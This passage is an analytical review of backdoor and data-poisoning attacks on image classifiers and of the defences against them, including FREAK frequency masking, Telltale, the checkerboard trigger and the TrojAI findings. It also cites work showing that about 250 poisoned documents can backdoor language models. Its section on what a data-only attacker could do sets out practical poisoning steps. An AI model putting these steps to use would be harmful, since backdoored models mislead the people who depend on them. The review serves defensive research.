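Hammoud and colleagues tried this in a separate experiment. They set the magnitudes of an image's most sensitive frequencies to zero and trained a second neural network to rebuild them. They trained it to reduce errors in both the pixels of the rebuilt image and the logarithms of its Fourier magnitudes. The idea comes from Februus, an earlier defence that removes a suspicious region of an image and fills the gap.

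On CIFAR-10, the results were good for all three frequency attacks. Each cell gives the clean accuracy first and the attack success rate second:

| Attack | No defence | 25% of frequencies masked | 50% masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 attack | 94.43%, 100.00% | 93.54%, 7.03% | 92.29%, 5.59% |
| FTrojan | 92.84%, 100.00% | 91.06%, 0.85% | 89.22%, 0.65% |
| FIBA | 92.51%, 96.54% | 90.02%, 14.55% | 87.10%, 5.59% |

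The masking is essential. When they passed images through the second network without masking them, the 2021 attack still succeeded 92.89% of the time.

Hammoud and colleagues compare this method with nine others, including blurring, JPEG compression and an autoencoder, and conclude that it best balances clean accuracy and attack success. The clean accuracy results strongly support this. Masking a quarter of the frequencies lowered clean accuracy by between 0.9 and 2.5 percentage points, while each of the other methods lowered it by more than seven.

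The attack success rates are harder to compare. The non-zero rates for all nine other methods, including JPEG compression and the autoencoder, are multiples of 1/14, so Hammoud and colleagues probably tested these methods on just 14 triggered images. Most of the rates for their own method aren't multiples of 1/14, so they probably come from a larger sample. It is therefore unclear whether JPEG compression removes the trigger more reliably than masking, even though the 2021 attack's measured success rate was zero with JPEG compression and 7.03% with masking.

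*Lite-BD* (2026) describes a later purification method that also searches for the trigger's frequencies, but without gradients. After a first round of image transformations, it removes one frequency band at a time and checks whether the network's prediction changes. When removing any one of several bands would disrupt the trigger, the method favors the higher frequencies, because removing them damages the picture's content less. It needs only the network's predictions, so a user without access to the weights could apply it.

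Hammoud and colleagues' masking method had a much worse trade-off between clean accuracy and attack success on ImageNet's large images, though they give no figures. They suggest that a different rebuilding network and training objective might help.

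## Later tests and what the two papers mean for data poisoning

Hammoud and Ghanem worked on both the 2021 attack and FREAK, so FREAK's results against that attack are not an independent check on either method. Independent tests of FREAK are hard to find, but *Checkerboard* includes one.

### An outside test of FREAK

The trigger in *Checkerboard* makes alternate pixels slightly lighter and darker, in a chessboard pattern. The researchers derived it by reasoning about pixels, but it is also a single frequency component. It is the two-dimensional version of the wave −1, +1, −1, +1, which has the highest frequency possible in an image. One might therefore expect FREAK to do well against it.

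FREAK missed more than half of the triggered inputs on both CIFAR-10 and IN-100, which consists of 100 ImageNet classes. With 160 clean images for calibration, the same number that Hammoud and colleagues used, it caught 49.05% of triggered inputs on CIFAR-10 and flagged 13.86% of clean ones. On IN-100, it caught 30.08% of triggered inputs and flagged 6.79% of clean ones. These results are better than chance. Few of the missed inputs can be cases where the trigger failed to work, since the attack success rate was 95.72% on CIFAR-10 and 83.76% on IN-100.

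The researchers' explanation is that a faint pattern spread over the image doesn't produce the strong frequency anomaly that FREAK needs. Faintness alone can't explain the result, though, because FREAK caught nearly all inputs with the 2021 attack's trigger, whose average error was less than one grey level. The researchers' own trigger changes pixels by up to 10 grey levels on CIFAR-10 and 16 on IN-100.

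How the networks learned the backdoor may matter more. Hammoud and colleagues used tens of thousands of poisoned images, whereas the checkerboard attack used only correctly labelled images, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 520 on IN-100. A network can fit correctly labelled images partly from their ordinary content, so it may react less distinctly to the trigger.

FREAK's original tests probably didn't cover this case. They included SIG, which normally keeps labels correct, but an ImageNet class has only about 1,300 images, or 0.1% of the dataset. If the SIG test also used a poisoning rate of at least 5%, nearly all of its poisoned images must have had false labels.

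FREAK's settings could also have contributed. The standard setting marks 5,000 frequencies, but a CIFAR-10 image has only 1,024 components in each of its three colour channels, so the CIFAR-10 test must have used a different setting.

Other defences also performed poorly. PoisonSpot, which looks for poisoned images in a training set, found one of the 20 poisoned images on CIFAR-10 and flagged 73.84% of the clean ones. Strong blurring of the inputs reduced the attack's success to almost zero on CIFAR-10, but the researchers then adapted the attack to withstand it. Blurring can also reduce accuracy on clean images. When Hammoud and colleagues tried a mild blur against the 2021 attack, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.43% to 63.96%.

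### What an attacker who only supplies data could do

The 2021 attack assumes a dishonest trainer, but a contributor of training images could carry out much of it. The contributor could train a stand-in network, draw its heat map and use that to choose the trigger. The stand-in would not need the same design as the victim's network, since triggers designed for other networks also worked on ResNet18. But those networks were all trained on CIFAR-10, so the experiment doesn't show whether a trigger would work as well if the stand-in were trained on different images. Hammoud and Ghanem add that a trigger designed for another network is not guaranteed to keep the victim's heat map close to a clean network's.

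The contributor would also need to control the labels, as someone paid to collect and label images does. Someone who only supplies photographs for other people to label would not have that control. False labels also make the attack easier to notice, because a person checking the data could spot a truck labelled "airplane" even if the trigger is invisible.

The checkerboard attack avoids this problem, but not every faint wave works with correct labels. In the same CIFAR-10 test, with the same number of poisoned images and the same limit on pixel changes, SIG's stripes had a success rate of 0.36%.

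A trainer can measure how well the backdoor works, add poisoned images until the attack succeeds, and only then deliver the network. A contributor has to guess how many images will be enough. This is a serious handicap for the 2021 attack, because 200 poisoned CIFAR-10 images were plenty for five of the six networks but almost useless on VGG19. A contributor also can't use the variant that trains only one network, because it requires pausing training partway through to draw the heat map and poison the data.

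Lossy compression, such as JPEG, is another obstacle. A trainer can feed altered pixels straight into the network, but contributed images are usually compressed when people store or send them. Li and colleagues found that this can stop invisible triggers from planting a backdoor at all, and they argue that tests on uncompressed images make such attacks look too effective.

The effect of compression on the 2021 attack is less clear. JPEG compression removed the trigger from images given to a trained network, but a network still learned the backdoor when Hammoud and Ghanem included compressed poisoned images in its training data. Li and colleagues also show that an attacker who controls the compression can preserve a trigger, so a defender shouldn't assume that JPEG files are safe.

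A frequency trigger is also harder than a patch to get into the trained network's inputs. Gu and colleagues could put a Post-it note on a real stop sign, but an attacker has to edit the image file to overwrite its frequency components.

### Why percentages can mislead

An attacker who contributes images to a dataset can't always work out from a poisoning rate how many to supply. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 poisoned documents could backdoor language models of very different sizes, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. If the number needed stays the same as the dataset grows, the percentage needed shrinks, and a defender who assumes that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data will underestimate the risk.

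The 2021 attack doesn't follow such a simple rule across image collections. On ResNet18, 500 poisoned images were enough for CIFAR-10, but about 6,400 were too few for ImageNet, which has larger pictures and 100 times as many classes. For the other networks, the smallest number Hammoud and Ghanem tried on ImageNet worked, so the minimum is unknown.

A small percentage of the training set can also be a large percentage of one class. The 520 poisoned images in the IN-100 test of *Checkerboard* make up 0.4% of the training set but 40% of the target class. A contributor to a large, mixed dataset might easily supply 0.4% of it, but would find it much harder to supply 40% of one class.

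### Guarding a network or cleaning its training data

FREAK suits a customer who has bought a finished network and has some trusted clean images, but it leaves the backdoor in the network.

Someone who trains on untrusted images can instead try to find and remove the poisoned ones before training the final network. They could run FREAK on the training images after a first round of training, but Hammoud and colleagues tested it only as a check on inputs to a finished network. A method for cleaning data also has to find nearly every poisoned image. With the checkerboard trigger, a single poisoned image in CIFAR-10 gave an attack success rate of 74.41%, so removing half of the 20 would achieve little.

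Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025) present Telltale, a method designed for cleaning data, in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*. It first trains a network on the suspect data and records the network's loss, a measure of its error, on each example throughout training. Gao and colleagues reason that the network is learning two tasks, the real one and the backdoor, so the loss should change differently for poisoned examples.

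The loss curves of clean and poisoned examples overlap too much to separate directly. Telltale keeps only the part of each curve after training has settled and converts it into frequencies. A clustering algorithm then groups similar results and treats the outliers as poisoned. Because these frequencies describe how the loss changes over time, not the patterns in an image, the method also works on sound and text.

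In all their tests, Telltale found at least 95.52% of the poisoned examples and flagged no more than 0.61% of the clean ones. Unlike spectral signatures, it doesn't require the defender to know the poisoning rate. It also needs no trusted clean data. The conference slides for *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* give 0.05% as the lowest poisoning rate at which it works, which would be 25 images in CIFAR-10.

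At the worst of these rates, Telltale would miss about 22 of 500 poisoned images in a CIFAR-10 training set and remove about 300 of the 49,500 clean ones. Losing 300 clean images would hardly matter. The 22 poisoned images might not matter either if they came from the 2021 attack and the network was a ResNet18, since even 50 had almost no effect in that case. With the checkerboard trigger, 22 would be more than enough to implant the backdoor.

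A customer who has no access to the training data can't use Telltale. Gao and colleagues advise people to avoid outsourcing training where possible, and to train the model themselves if security or safety depends on it. They argue that an attacker who controls the training can adapt the backdoor to the defences.

### When triggered inputs are rare

False alarms cost little in a one-off cleaning, but a detector that checks live inputs keeps producing them. If p is the share of inputs that carry the trigger, D is the detection rate and F is the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

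pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

In the earlier example, where one input in 1,000 carried the 2021 attack's trigger, about 6% of alarms would be real. With FREAK's slightly better rates for FTrojan, the share would be 6.7%. With the rates from *Checkerboard*, it would be only 0.35% on CIFAR-10, or about one alarm in 280, and 0.44% on IN-100.

Making the threshold stricter by raising α from 1 to 4 would make about 20% of alarms real for the 2021 attack. That estimate is shaky because it depends on a false-alarm rate of 0.39%, which may come from a single clean image out of 256. For FIBA, the same change raises the share of real alarms only from 1.7% to 4.9%.

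Most alarms would be false unless the trigger were fairly common. At α = 1, half of the alarms would be real if one input in 65 carried the 2021 attack's trigger. For half to be real with the checkerboard trigger on CIFAR-10, more than one input in five would have to carry it.

### Frequencies as a place to look

Recent studies point to different frequency bands for a defender to watch. High frequencies were crucial to many of the invisible triggers that Li and colleagues studied, but in *FreqDoor*, Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan (2026) found the opposite with vision-language models, which describe pictures or answer questions about them. Low frequencies alone set off their backdoor 50% to 56% of the time, and high frequencies at most 3.2% of the time. Part of this gap may be due to trigger strength, since the low-frequency version changed the pixels about eight times as much.

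FREAK doesn't limit the defender to one frequency band, because it measures which frequencies the network is sensitive to. But it would need changes to work on a captioning model, because it starts from the score of a single top class, and a caption is a sequence of words, each with its own scores.

Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, report on TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that mainly developed ways to detect backdoors in finished models. They consider trigger inversion, which tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model, arguably the most successful approach. Neural Cleanse, an early example, missed the 2021 attack. The programme's detectors easily became too specialised to the models used to develop them, and techniques that worked on images often failed on language.

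Clean models also caused false alarms. Some had learned misleading shortcuts from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass, and detectors can flag these as backdoors. This makes FREAK's false-alarm rate on networks without a backdoor more important, but that rate is unreported.

Backdoors that work less reliably may be harder to detect. Four TrojAI detectors had perfect scores on a set of language models whose backdoors worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable backdoors, their results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. But in another test, on models that answer questions about a text, most detectors did almost as well on the less reliable backdoors. Hammoud and colleagues tested FREAK only on frequency attacks with a success rate above 95%, so its performance on less reliable ones is unknown.

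Reese and colleagues conclude that no single safeguard is enough. They recommend combining careful data sourcing, checks on a model's origin, input filters and monitoring during use. They also consider completely removing a backdoor an unsolved problem, because a defender can't be certain that a repaired model is clean.
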